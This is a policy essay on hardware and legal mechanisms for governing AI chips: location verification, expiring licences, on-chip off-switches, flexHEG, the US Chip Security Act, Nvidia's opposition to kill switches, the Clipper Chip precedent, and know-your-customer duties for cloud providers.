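None of this requires new hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a system with a dozen or more landmark servers. Ansari cites an estimate of several dozen, which would cost less than $1 million in total to set up and maintain for several years. That is less than the price of 40 H100s at $25,000 each. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says working prototypes already exist on H100s. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to guard its TPUs against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

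The main weakness is that the result is only as trustworthy as the chip's key and the software around it. Voltgrid News reports a warning that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. A chip that stays offline sends no response, and the regulator then has to find out whether it has been smuggled or is just switched off for repairs.

### Licences that expire

A location check only produces information. If it suggests that a batch of chips is in China, American officials still can't seize them from the data centre. An expiring licence would give officials some power over such chips, because each chip would need fresh permission at regular intervals to keep working normally.

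A secure unit in the chip stores a digital licence with an end date, signed by an authority chosen by the government. Before that date, the owner applies for a new licence. The authority confirms that the owner has met its conditions, for instance that the chip passed its last location check, and signs a licence valid only for that chip. The unit checks the signature and lets the chip keep running. If no valid licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

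Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-day job would take more than three months. The RAND researchers compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that Intel uses to control access to features of its processors. The owner of a data centre with no internet connection could still take part, because a licence is a small file that somebody can carry in on a memory stick.

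A licence could also expire after a set number of operations instead of on a set date. If each licence covered 10^21 operations, an H100 doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would use one up in about 29 days. A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, would use 100,000 licences. If a company requested three or four renewals for each of 29,000 chips within 100 days, the authority would know that the company had enough compute for a run of that size, without seeing the model or the data. It would not know whether the company had used the compute for one large training run or to answer millions of customers' questions.

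By itself, a valid licence proves only that the authority recently approved the chip. It can show more if the authority sets stricter conditions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the authority could renew a licence only after auditors had received evidence that the chip's past use met agreed rules.

They also think new firmware might be enough to add licences to existing chips. The chip maker would be hard to replace here, because secure chips accept only firmware with the manufacturer's signature. A government that wrote its own licensing software would still need Nvidia to sign it. The H100 already has several of the necessary parts, including keys that Nvidia fixes in the hardware during manufacture and the ability to produce attestations. Nvidia added them so that cloud customers could keep their data private, and Ansari sees a substantial gap between doing that and resisting a government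 that has the chip in its own laboratory. Sastry and colleagues were more sceptical in 2024 and called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

Ansari considers the main objection political, because whoever signs the licences can shut down other countries' data centres. Few governments would buy hardware on those terms if they had an alternative. A system could require signatures from several countries before it disabled anything, but Ansari found no detailed design for such a system.

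### Off-switches inside the chip

If a single unit checks the licence, an attacker who defeats that unit can use the whole chip without one. Petrie has proposed spreading the check across the chip, in a design that Ansari summarises. Thousands of small security blocks would each check licences independently, keep their own count of the remaining allowance and control a small piece of essential circuitry. When the allowance reached zero, the block would switch off its piece, and the chip would make errors that left it unusable.

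The chip runs only while it has a current approval, much as a train runs only while the driver keeps a pedal pressed. Nobody has to send the chip a command to stop, so hiding it from the network doesn't keep it running.

The extra circuitry would be small. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

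An off-switch would only make a licence harder to ignore. It wouldn't verify where the chip is or what work it does, and it would create some new risks. Its blocks are spread across the surface of the chip, with no single protective shell around them. The manufacturer would also fix the authority's public keys permanently in the circuits so that an owner couldn't replace them, but then the authority couldn't replace them either if somebody stole the matching private key.

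Chip makers could not add these blocks to chips that have already left the factory. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. If Nvidia started in January 2027, most of the relevant chips would have off-switches between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

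The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne wrote their technical study of it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. In a flexHEG, a guarantee processor checks the AI chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering.

In the most robust design, all data travelling between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre has to pass through the guarantee processor. It would work roughly as follows:

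1. The parties to an agreement write a rule, for example that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations without notice, and sign it. The processor accepts new rules only if enough of the parties have signed them.
2. While the AI chip works, the processor counts its operations and records hashes of the training data.
3. It exchanges encrypted records with the guarantee processors of the other chips in the same job, so that a run on 29,000 chips counts as one run.
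4. It compares the records with the rule and issues a signed statement that the developer complied. The statement doesn't reveal the model or the data.
5. If the job breaks the rule, the processor can block further data and so stop the work.
6. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys or disables the chip for good.

A developer could use such a system to show how much compute went into a model, which data it was trained on and how the training worked. The system could also support claims that something did not happen. For example, if the records account for all the work a company's chips did last year, those chips had no capacity left for a secret training run. This only works for chips that the inspectors know about.

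How strong the enclosure has to be depends on whether the chip's owner is making a claim about the past or a promise about the future. For claims about the past, Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient if an inspector can detect tampering afterwards, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Promises about the future need an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets in, because otherwise the owner could make the promise, break the seal and keep using the chip. Ansari thinks evidence of tampering is the appropriate standard, as in nuclear inspections, since nobody can build a device that a determined government could never open. That seems right for a treaty whose members mainly fear secret cheating, but it offers less protection against a thief, who doesn't care whether anybody notices later.

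Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to add these functions to AI chips. Software on the neighbouring general-purpose processors is the quickest, followed by new firmware, but both depend on the limited protection in today's hardware. A separate component added to finished machines could be more secure. A guarantee processor built into the AI chip would be the hardest to remove but the slowest to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years until the older chips no longer mattered for advanced AI. That makes an estimated total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

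Outsiders could perhaps build the added component without Nvidia's help, as a replacement for the network card that connects each AI chip to the others. This slightly weakens the case for a duty on chip makers, because a government could buy or commission the part elsewhere. But attaching such cards securely to chips whose design is a trade secret would still be difficult.

Petrie and Aarne want to keep the extra cost to 1 or 2% in ordinary circumstances (for example, $30,000 to $60,000 on a $3 million rack of 72 GPUs), though they think 5% ($150,000) would be acceptable to satisfy regulations and 20% ($600,000) with high-level support. Nobody knows yet whether a real system would stay within these limits. Ansari notes that no published work has established how much performance is lost when all data must pass through an extra processor, and that this processor would be a single point of failure.

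The proposal aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still placed it among the mechanisms that need research and development. Across the 20 ratings, the mechanisms that are ready, such as cloud providers' billing records, on-site inspections and export controls, mostly don't involve the chip. The least developed are those an international treaty would need most, such as counters and off-switches in the hardware.

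Ansari adds that time is limited, because the plan depends on a handful of companies designing and making nearly all advanced chips, and that may no longer be true when the hardware is ready. Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models with less compute, so a limit on operations becomes less useful every year. This is a problem for the middle position, because the location checks that could be in use soon serve export policy. The hardware that could provide some information about how a developer trained a model is probably at least four years away, and no large chip maker has announced that it is building it.

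### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to turn this view into law is the US Chip Security Act, which concerns smuggling rather than model safety. One of its backers is Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, his original plan called for regulators to write rules for tracking chips after their sale and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from starting up.

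Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Act in May 2025, and Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, with Foster among the cosponsors. Both versions kept the location tracking, but the rule against chips starting up became, at most, something for the Commerce Department to study later. That August, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

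On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The table compares Huizenga's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the committee's version, which Rehman (2026) quotes and criticises in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law unless the table gives another starting point.

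| | May 2025 text | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement for exported AI chips | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably shows whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip |
| Choice of mechanism | Any feasible technique for verifying location | On-site audits, company statements, location checks by signal, or other methods; the Commerce Department chooses |
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
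| Deadline for rules on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| What follows from the study | The department must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate, within two years of the study | The department may require them, within two years of the study |

If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the original deadline for location checks would have been about the end of June 2027. The committee's text would require some kind of mechanism by the end of December 2027 and might not require further ones until the end of 2030.

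The choice of mechanism matters more than the dates. The original text would have required chip makers to add a new function to every exported AI chip, or at least to its software. Under the committee's text, an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might satisfy the department by periodically confirming that all its chips are still there, and Nvidia would then not have to change anything. A July 2025 draft on the U.S. House of Representatives website already allowed audits or certifications in place of location checks.

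Huizenga narrowed the duty further in an amendment he offered in June 2026 to a larger bill, apparently the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the department report its plans to Congress after 210 days, propose rules after 270 and finish them within a year. It doesn't direct the department to require anything that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It exempts foundries unless they also design the chips. The department could waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if it found that they were an undue burden on American competitiveness.

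The amended Act also falls far short of a duty on model safety in two other ways. The 2025 text directed the department to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is calculating. The 2026 amendment omits them, although it lets the department examine other methods it considers appropriate. It also doesn't direct the department to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, where the largest American developers have much of their computing power.

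The government's costs would be low. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. It expected the private costs of supplying information to stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a costly mandate. But that estimate leaves out what the mechanisms themselves would cost Nvidia, because the office doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate.

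### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly argues that location technologies can be brittle, that nobody has tested them at scale and that some are easy to fool.

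Foster, however, says that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". He also says that they never put anything in writing. He gave this account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't answer the magazine's requests to confirm it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

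A cosponsor's memory of private conversations is weak evidence on its own, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling location verification by software "technically feasible to develop". The prototypes on H100s and the reports about Alphabet's TPUs also suggest that it is feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its own location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. After that, it is hard to see how the basic technique could be infeasible.

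The industry's argument about scale is stronger. The Action Fund reports that trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect, and objects that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. The objection is fair, but false alarms are a real concern. If a million exported chips each got one check a day and one check in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, such as a network fault, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day, or 100 for each of the ten new employees at BIS. The committee's text eases the problem by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they have to report a failure. Starting with one region or one type of chip would also help, and the June amendment would let the department set different requirements for different regions.

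The later texts are also hard to call infeasible, because they allow audits or company statements. Companies have long counted and inspected their equipment, and Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable now. Such a mandate could still be expensive or ineffective.

### Is the bill too weak?

Some critics think Congress has conceded too much. Rehman, a blogger who supports a halt to advanced AI development and has no legal background, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". Owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare, so Rehman wants random or short-notice inspections like those for nuclear material. The Commerce Department could require these in its own rules, since "periodic" doesn't exclude surprise visits. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long for such a fast-moving technology, and blames industry pressure for the extension.

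Rehman's last objection concerns the list of exported chips, which would show where each chip is and who uses it. Both the committee's text and the earlier one allow the department to keep this list, but neither requires it. The list could later help verify a treaty on AI development, because inspectors must know how many chips exist to tell whether any are missing. It is also the part of the Act that could matter most for model safety, though its purpose is to catch smugglers.

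The Act's supporters have been trying to attach it to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga had already drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), apparently for the previous year's bill. In mid-November 2026, negotiators were considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for the fiscal year 2027 defence bill. Rehman expected that bill's final text in December. Lawmakers were still weighing the Act at the end of November.

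Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. The bill would restore the half of his original plan that the Chip Security Act left out.

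## The view that chips should carry no controls over their users

Opponents of built-in controls think only a chip's owner should control it. Nvidia set out this position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement by its chief security officer, Reber, on 5 August 2025. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, and a kill switch lets somebody disable a device remotely. Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs have neither and never should.

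### Nvidia's argument

Reber's main argument is that a kill switch would make chips less secure. Engineers normally protect a system with several independent safeguards, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. But if one cryptographic key can authorise a shutdown, whoever steals the key can shut down every chip that accepts it, which gives criminals and foreign intelligence services an obvious reason to look for it. Reber calls this a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and companies hurried to fix after researchers found them, and argues that a government that orders a kill switch is ordering a new flaw to be built in.

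A kill switch could also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars contain Nvidia GPUs, so a mistaken or malicious shutdown could leave a hospital without its scanner. This is a good argument against putting a kill switch in every GPU, but a weaker one against the Chip Security Act, which covers only export-controlled AI chips. Few of those are likely to be inside a scanner, though a hospital might depend on them in a data centre, for instance to analyse its scans.

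Reber also warns that controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". He compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Few people would buy that car if they could get a similar one elsewhere.

Reber accepts some monitoring. Nvidia offers software for diagnostics, performance monitoring and bug reports, and he doesn't object to phone features such as "find my phone", because they are optional and the user controls them. He therefore objects to functions that the owner can't refuse. His position still conflicts with most proposals for enforcing export controls, since a smuggler would turn off anything optional.

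### The H20 dispute

Five days before the statement, on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a slower chip designed for China. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. The Trump administration had lifted its April ban on H20 sales only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

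The regulator gave little public evidence, judging by the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. It didn't describe any test of an H20 or identify such a function in one. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) nevertheless reported that the CAC had asserted the technology was in the chip. The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

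A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of it.

This supports Reber's point about trust, because a bill that Congress had not passed was enough to put sales at risk. But China is a poor test of what other customers would do, since a cloud company in Malaysia, for example, has different interests. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested domestic ones for sensitive posts. American officials had also said publicly that H20 sales could hold back Huawei, which gave Beijing another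 reason to discourage those sales.

Nvidia's position also has a weakness. The company keeps most of its firmware's source code private, so customers largely have to take its word that nothing is hidden in it. A documented function that independent experts had examined might reassure them more than a denial.

### The Clipper Chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an American attempt in the 1990s to give the public strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone accessory that encrypted calls too well for anyone to listen in practically, and officials worried that criminals would use it. As Blaze (2011) recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, hurriedly designed the Clipper Chip as an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government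 promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

The White House announced the chip on 16 April 1993 in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) and presented it as a voluntary programme. The chip relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of a key in case somebody with legal authority needs it:

1. Each chip has a serial number and its own secret unit key. Two separate agencies each hold a number, and only the two numbers together produce that key.
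2. When two people start a call, their devices agree on a session key, which encrypts that call only.
3. The chip encrypts the session key with its unit key and adds its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors and tampering. It encrypts this whole packet again with a family key that all compatible chips share, and sends it along with the call.
4. The chip at the other end checks the packet and refuses to decrypt the call if the check fails.
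5. Police who have tapped the line open the packet with the family key and read the serial number.
6. With legal authorisation, normally a court order, they get both numbers from the agencies and put the unit key together. That gives them the session key and so the conversation.

Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T, found the weakness in the fourth step by experimenting with a card that the NSA had given him. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it had to rely on the checksum. A sixteen-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so someone trying random packets would find an acceptable one after about 65,000 attempts, which was little work even for the computers of 1993. The caller could then use the NSA's encryption while sending a packet that contained nothing useful to the police.

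Reber writes that the flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. This is misleading, because the flaw Blaze found let users shut the government out, not listen to other people's calls. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, makes the same point in a passage that Cryptography Engineering's *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes. Clipper is therefore better evidence that a control can fail to constrain its targets than that it exposes everyone else. Blaze did consider the database of keys a very attractive target for eavesdroppers, but Clipper faded away before that danger was tested much.

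Blaze doesn't think the flaw he discovered was the main reason Clipper failed. Clipper needed special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt for almost nothing, and criminals had no reason to choose a system that the police could open. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups, and concluded that the industry's fear of losing foreign customers was most likely decisive. None of the 11 named the flaw as the main reason. The government was still pursuing key escrow in 1997, three years after Blaze found the flaw.

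Microsoft and other companies, with Microsoft leading the lobbying, argued that foreigners wouldn't trust American products if the US government could get the keys. In October 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the companies' argument, and Jim Dempsey, who worked for a digital-rights group at the time, said the argument became nearly immovable whether or not it was true. Eleven interviews conducted some 25 years later, with people who may want to defend their own part in events, can't settle how much the argument mattered. One of those interviewed, a former NSA technical director, thought court rulings had mattered most. Still, Nvidia's warning about trust is much the same as Microsoft's, which prevailed without anyone really testing it.

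### How far Clipper resembles today's proposals

Clipper gave the government the content of a conversation, whereas a location check gives it a distance and leaves the model and the data alone. The designs also differ in what a thief could do after breaking into the organisation that runs them:

| Design | What the organisation holds | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper Chip | The unit keys and the family key | Decrypt any Clipper call the thief can tap |
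| Remote kill switch | A key that signs shutdown commands | Disable every chip that receives the command |
| Expiring licence | A key that signs licences | Keep smuggled chips running |
| Location check | Public keys and a list of locations | Find out where the chips are |

Reber's security argument is very strong against a remote kill switch and fairly weak against a location check. Expiring licences fall in between. A stolen signing key would defeat the purpose of the licences but wouldn't stop anyone's chips. However, an attacker could stop all the chips without stealing anything by keeping the licensing authority offline for long enough.

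Buyers of AI chips also have fewer alternatives than buyers of encryption software had. In June 1993 a software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones, and anybody could copy free encryption software from the internet. Huawei is almost the only seller of advanced AI chips outside the United States, and it still ships relatively few. Foreign customers would probably accept more controls from Nvidia than they would have from Microsoft, at least until Huawei catches up.

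The end of key escrow did less harm to the police than they had feared. According to Blaze, investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps that courts authorised in 2010, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could usually find the same information on a computer somewhere. An opponent of chip controls might hope that regulators will likewise find what they need elsewhere, such as in cloud providers' records. But strong encryption has become much more common since 2010, and Baker told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that criminals and terrorists were now misusing it as the NSA had predicted.

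### Are open checks different from backdoors?

Supporters of limited checks can reply that Reber is arguing against something they don't want. He writes that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, but a location check doesn't have to be secret. Nvidia could publish the design, let outside researchers try to break it and tell every buyer about it before the sale. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, even the original text of the Chip Security Act didn't mandate kill switches. A chip that only reports its location keeps working at full speed wherever it is.

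Data-centre chips such as the H100 can also already give cloud customers attestations, which are signed reports about the chip. A location check uses the same kind of key to sign one more message, a reply to a timing request. If attestation isn't a backdoor, it is hard to see why that reply would be one. Nvidia itself has required location checks for neoclouds abroad since November 2026.

Publishing the design deals with the secrecy, but not with the lack of consent. Owners willingly provide an attestation because it helps them convince their customers, whereas a compulsory location check helps a government catch owners who would rather not disclose where their chips are.

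In 2025 some technology policy experts objected that location tracking would raise privacy concerns and could eventually lead to more intrusive controls in the chip, according to Export Compliance Daily. Bill Foster's planned licensing bill suggests that this last concern was reasonable. But going from location tracking to disabling chips would be a large technical step, because a function that can only sign replies can't disable anything. The government would have to get new firmware or hardware into the chips, and probably a new law through Congress, before it could switch one off.

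### Nvidia's own restrictions on its customers

Nvidia has itself limited what customers can do with its GPUs when it had business reasons to. In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because people were also buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by running enormous numbers of calculations that helped to confirm transactions. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for a new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for professional miners at the same time, so the limit also gave miners a reason to buy a different Nvidia product.

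From late May 2021, the limit also applied to newly made cards of three other models. Their boxes were labeled "Lite Hash Rate", and cards that people had already bought kept their full speed, as Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Buyers thus knew about the control in advance, much as they would with the checks that supporters now propose. The control restricted a lawful use, and owners were not permitted to turn it off.

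Nvidia had said that users couldn't remove the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining because the chip, its firmware and the driver would perform a secure handshake, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the complete limit and couldn't recall the copies. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, observed that such systems are only as strong as their weakest part, here Nvidia's own driver team. Users then found partial ways round the limit, and by spring 2022, a little over a year after the launch, they had got round it completely on at least some cards, as PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

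Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, which left Nvidia's mining limiter without a purpose. A month later, Nvidia removed the limiter in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). A test in PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the change. With the new driver, an RTX 3080 Ti mined a currency similar to Ethereum at over 103 million calculations a second, up from 75 million.

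The limit's task was unusually easy, since it only had to detect one well-known calculation, and the people trying to get around it were making only about $5 a day from each card. It still lasted only about a year, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to restrict AI models in the same way. However, it relied heavily on the driver of a consumer product, and a year's delay can be useful when the problem is temporary. It is hard to tell whether gamers got more cards because of it.

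The limit also attracted criminals, as Reber's argument would predict. A hacking group threatened to publish a way round it unless Nvidia met its demands, and other people spread malware disguised as tools for removing it. Neither incident was close to the takeover of every chip that Reber warns about, but a control that many owners want to remove creates demand for unsafe software.

An older restriction, which needs no detection, is in the driver licence for Nvidia's GeForce and Titan gaming cards. Around the end of 2017, according to The Register (2018), Nvidia added a sentence under which the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, which includes mining. People who own a card can put it wherever they like, but they need Nvidia's driver to get its full performance, so the driver's terms effectively govern the card as well. Nvidia said it hadn't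 built these cards for data centres. Many people suspected that it wanted to sell more of its similar but more expensive Tesla GPUs, according to DatacenterDynamics in *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. Three years later Nvidia was slowing down mining on its cards, even though this licence had made an exception for it.

Nvidia could add a safety condition in the same way, for example by forbidding anyone to use its driver for a very large training run unless they test the resulting model. This would cost the company little and require no change to the chip. But a licence term only works on customers who worry about being sued, and Nvidia would have to discover a breach before it could sue.

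Nvidia doesn't argue that nobody should be responsible for dangerous models. In September 2023 it signed the White House promises that Suleyman wanted to impose on its customers. The same day, its chief scientist, Bill Dally, testified before a Senate subcommittee and suggested that making sure exceptionally large new models are safe is a natural role for regulators, according to Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*. Finkle adds that developers set the limits of their models when they train them.

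## The view that duties belong to developers and cloud providers

People who hold the fourth position agree with Nvidia that the chip is the wrong place for a safety check. But they want binding duties on developers and cloud providers, because they think these companies can prevent harm more cheaply than a chip maker can.

### The least-cost avoider

The argument rests on a principle from the economics of law. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* that in some situations the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay to prevent it. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider. Manta, in *Best Cost Avoider*, illustrates the idea with a factory whose pollution makes it hard for a nearby household to stay. Suppose the pollution does $100,000 of damage, a filter would cost the factory $20,000 and moving would cost the household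 $60,000. The factory is then the least-cost avoider and should buy the filter. If the filter cost $80,000, the household would have to move, even though it had done nothing wrong. Many people find that outcome unfair, and those who put property rights first would make the factory pay in both cases.

Calabresi later reframed the question as which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The case for chip makers as gatekeepers is weaker under this version. Nvidia might be able to block a model with a cheap firmware update, but it doesn't know which models to block, and its mistakes would harm its customers. A developer can test its model before anyone else has a copy.

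Building a safety check into chips could cost far more than testing models, by a rough calculation. In its latest quarter Nvidia sold about $108 billion of data-centre products to the two customer groups described earlier, so a check that added 1% to the price would cost those buyers about $1.1 billion a quarter. Even if a thorough safety test of a new model cost $10 million, that money would pay for over 100 tests, far more than the number of new leading models in three months. This comparison slightly understates the value of the hardware check, which might catch altered models that a pre-release test would miss.

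For other harms, the principle assigns responsibility to the chip maker. Only Nvidia can sign new firmware for its GPUs, so it may well be the least-cost avoider for smuggling.

Companies in a long supply chain often don't know which of them is the least-cost avoider, so each may leave a precaution to the others, or several may pay for the same one. A statute can assign the duty in advance, whereas a court applying ordinary liability law decides who had it only after the harm has occurred.

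Assigning the whole duty to one company risks making the product less safe, however. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, written by a researcher who worked on the underlying study, describes a mathematical model of two firms. One develops a general-purpose AI model and the other builds a product on it, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. Each chooses how much to invest in safety. Suppose that without regulation the developer would contribute 6 points of safety and the product company 4. If a regulator makes the product company responsible for a total of at least 9, the developer can cut its share to 2, because it knows the product company must supply the other 7. The product company then contributes more than before, but total safety falls from 10 points to 9.

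In the researchers' model, well-chosen requirements on both firms avoid this problem and can leave both better off. This is a reason to give duties to both developers and cloud providers, although the result is theoretical. The model doesn't include chip makers, but a weak check in the chip could plausibly cause the same problem if developers came to rely on it and did less testing themselves.

### Four roles for cloud providers

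Governments already use private companies to enforce rules on those companies' customers. Airlines, for example, keep records of passengers, check their identities and refuse to board some of them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four similar roles for cloud providers in AI, in addition to whatever the law requires of developers: securing, record-keeping, verifying and enforcing. A developer that rents 29,000 H100s for 100 days, as in the earlier example, would encounter all four.

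The provider would first have to protect the developer's weights, training data and algorithms from theft. Cloud providers already spend heavily on this, because customers would otherwise leave. Heim and colleagues think the law may need to require more, as it does for data centres that store medical or defence data. They add that the developer also has to protect its own systems, since a thief could otherwise steal the weights from there.

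Record-keeping would mostly use information that the provider already collects for billing. The provider would bill the customer in the example for 69.6 million chip-hours, which it could convert into about 10^26 operations. The provider would have to estimate how efficiently the chips worked, because at an H100's full speed the same hours would yield 2.5 times as many operations. If the model later caused harm, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained it.

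As a verifier, the provider would confirm who the customer is and check some of what the customer says about its work. Heim and colleagues expect that providers could usually distinguish a large training run from inference and measure the compute it used, without reading the customer's data. But providers can't currently confirm what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless they look at the customer's code and data directly. So a cloud provider can't judge whether a model is safe either. It could check that a developer has a licence, if the law required one.

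A cloud provider's greatest advantage over a chip maker is in enforcement. The provider could refuse to rent chips to a developer without the necessary licence, decline to run a model that breaks the rules, or shut down an AI system that had begun to spread from computer to computer. It could do all this without a special function in the chip, because it controls the power, the network and the customer's account.

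A cloud provider may not want to use that power against its best customers. Microsoft has long worked closely with OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. Google also trains its own models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to such internal use, so that a company couldn't escape them by saying it has no customer. But Google would then keep records on itself, and a regulator would need an independent way to check them.

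### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

The most detailed proposal for these duties is modelled on banking rules. American banks must identify their customers, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, watch for unusual activity and report it to the government. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose similar checks on anyone who rents enough computing power to train one of the most capable models.

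They suggested a first threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which by one estimate had cost $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it in 2023. A customer above the threshold would have to name its directors and anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company, and explain in general terms what the computing power was for. The provider would check the names against government registries and report customers that fitted a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of money was unclear.

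Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would catch customers whose use grew over time. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the customer with 29,000 chips would trigger them on days 50 and 80. In practice the provider would know much sooner, because a customer has to negotiate with a sales team to rent 29,000 chips.

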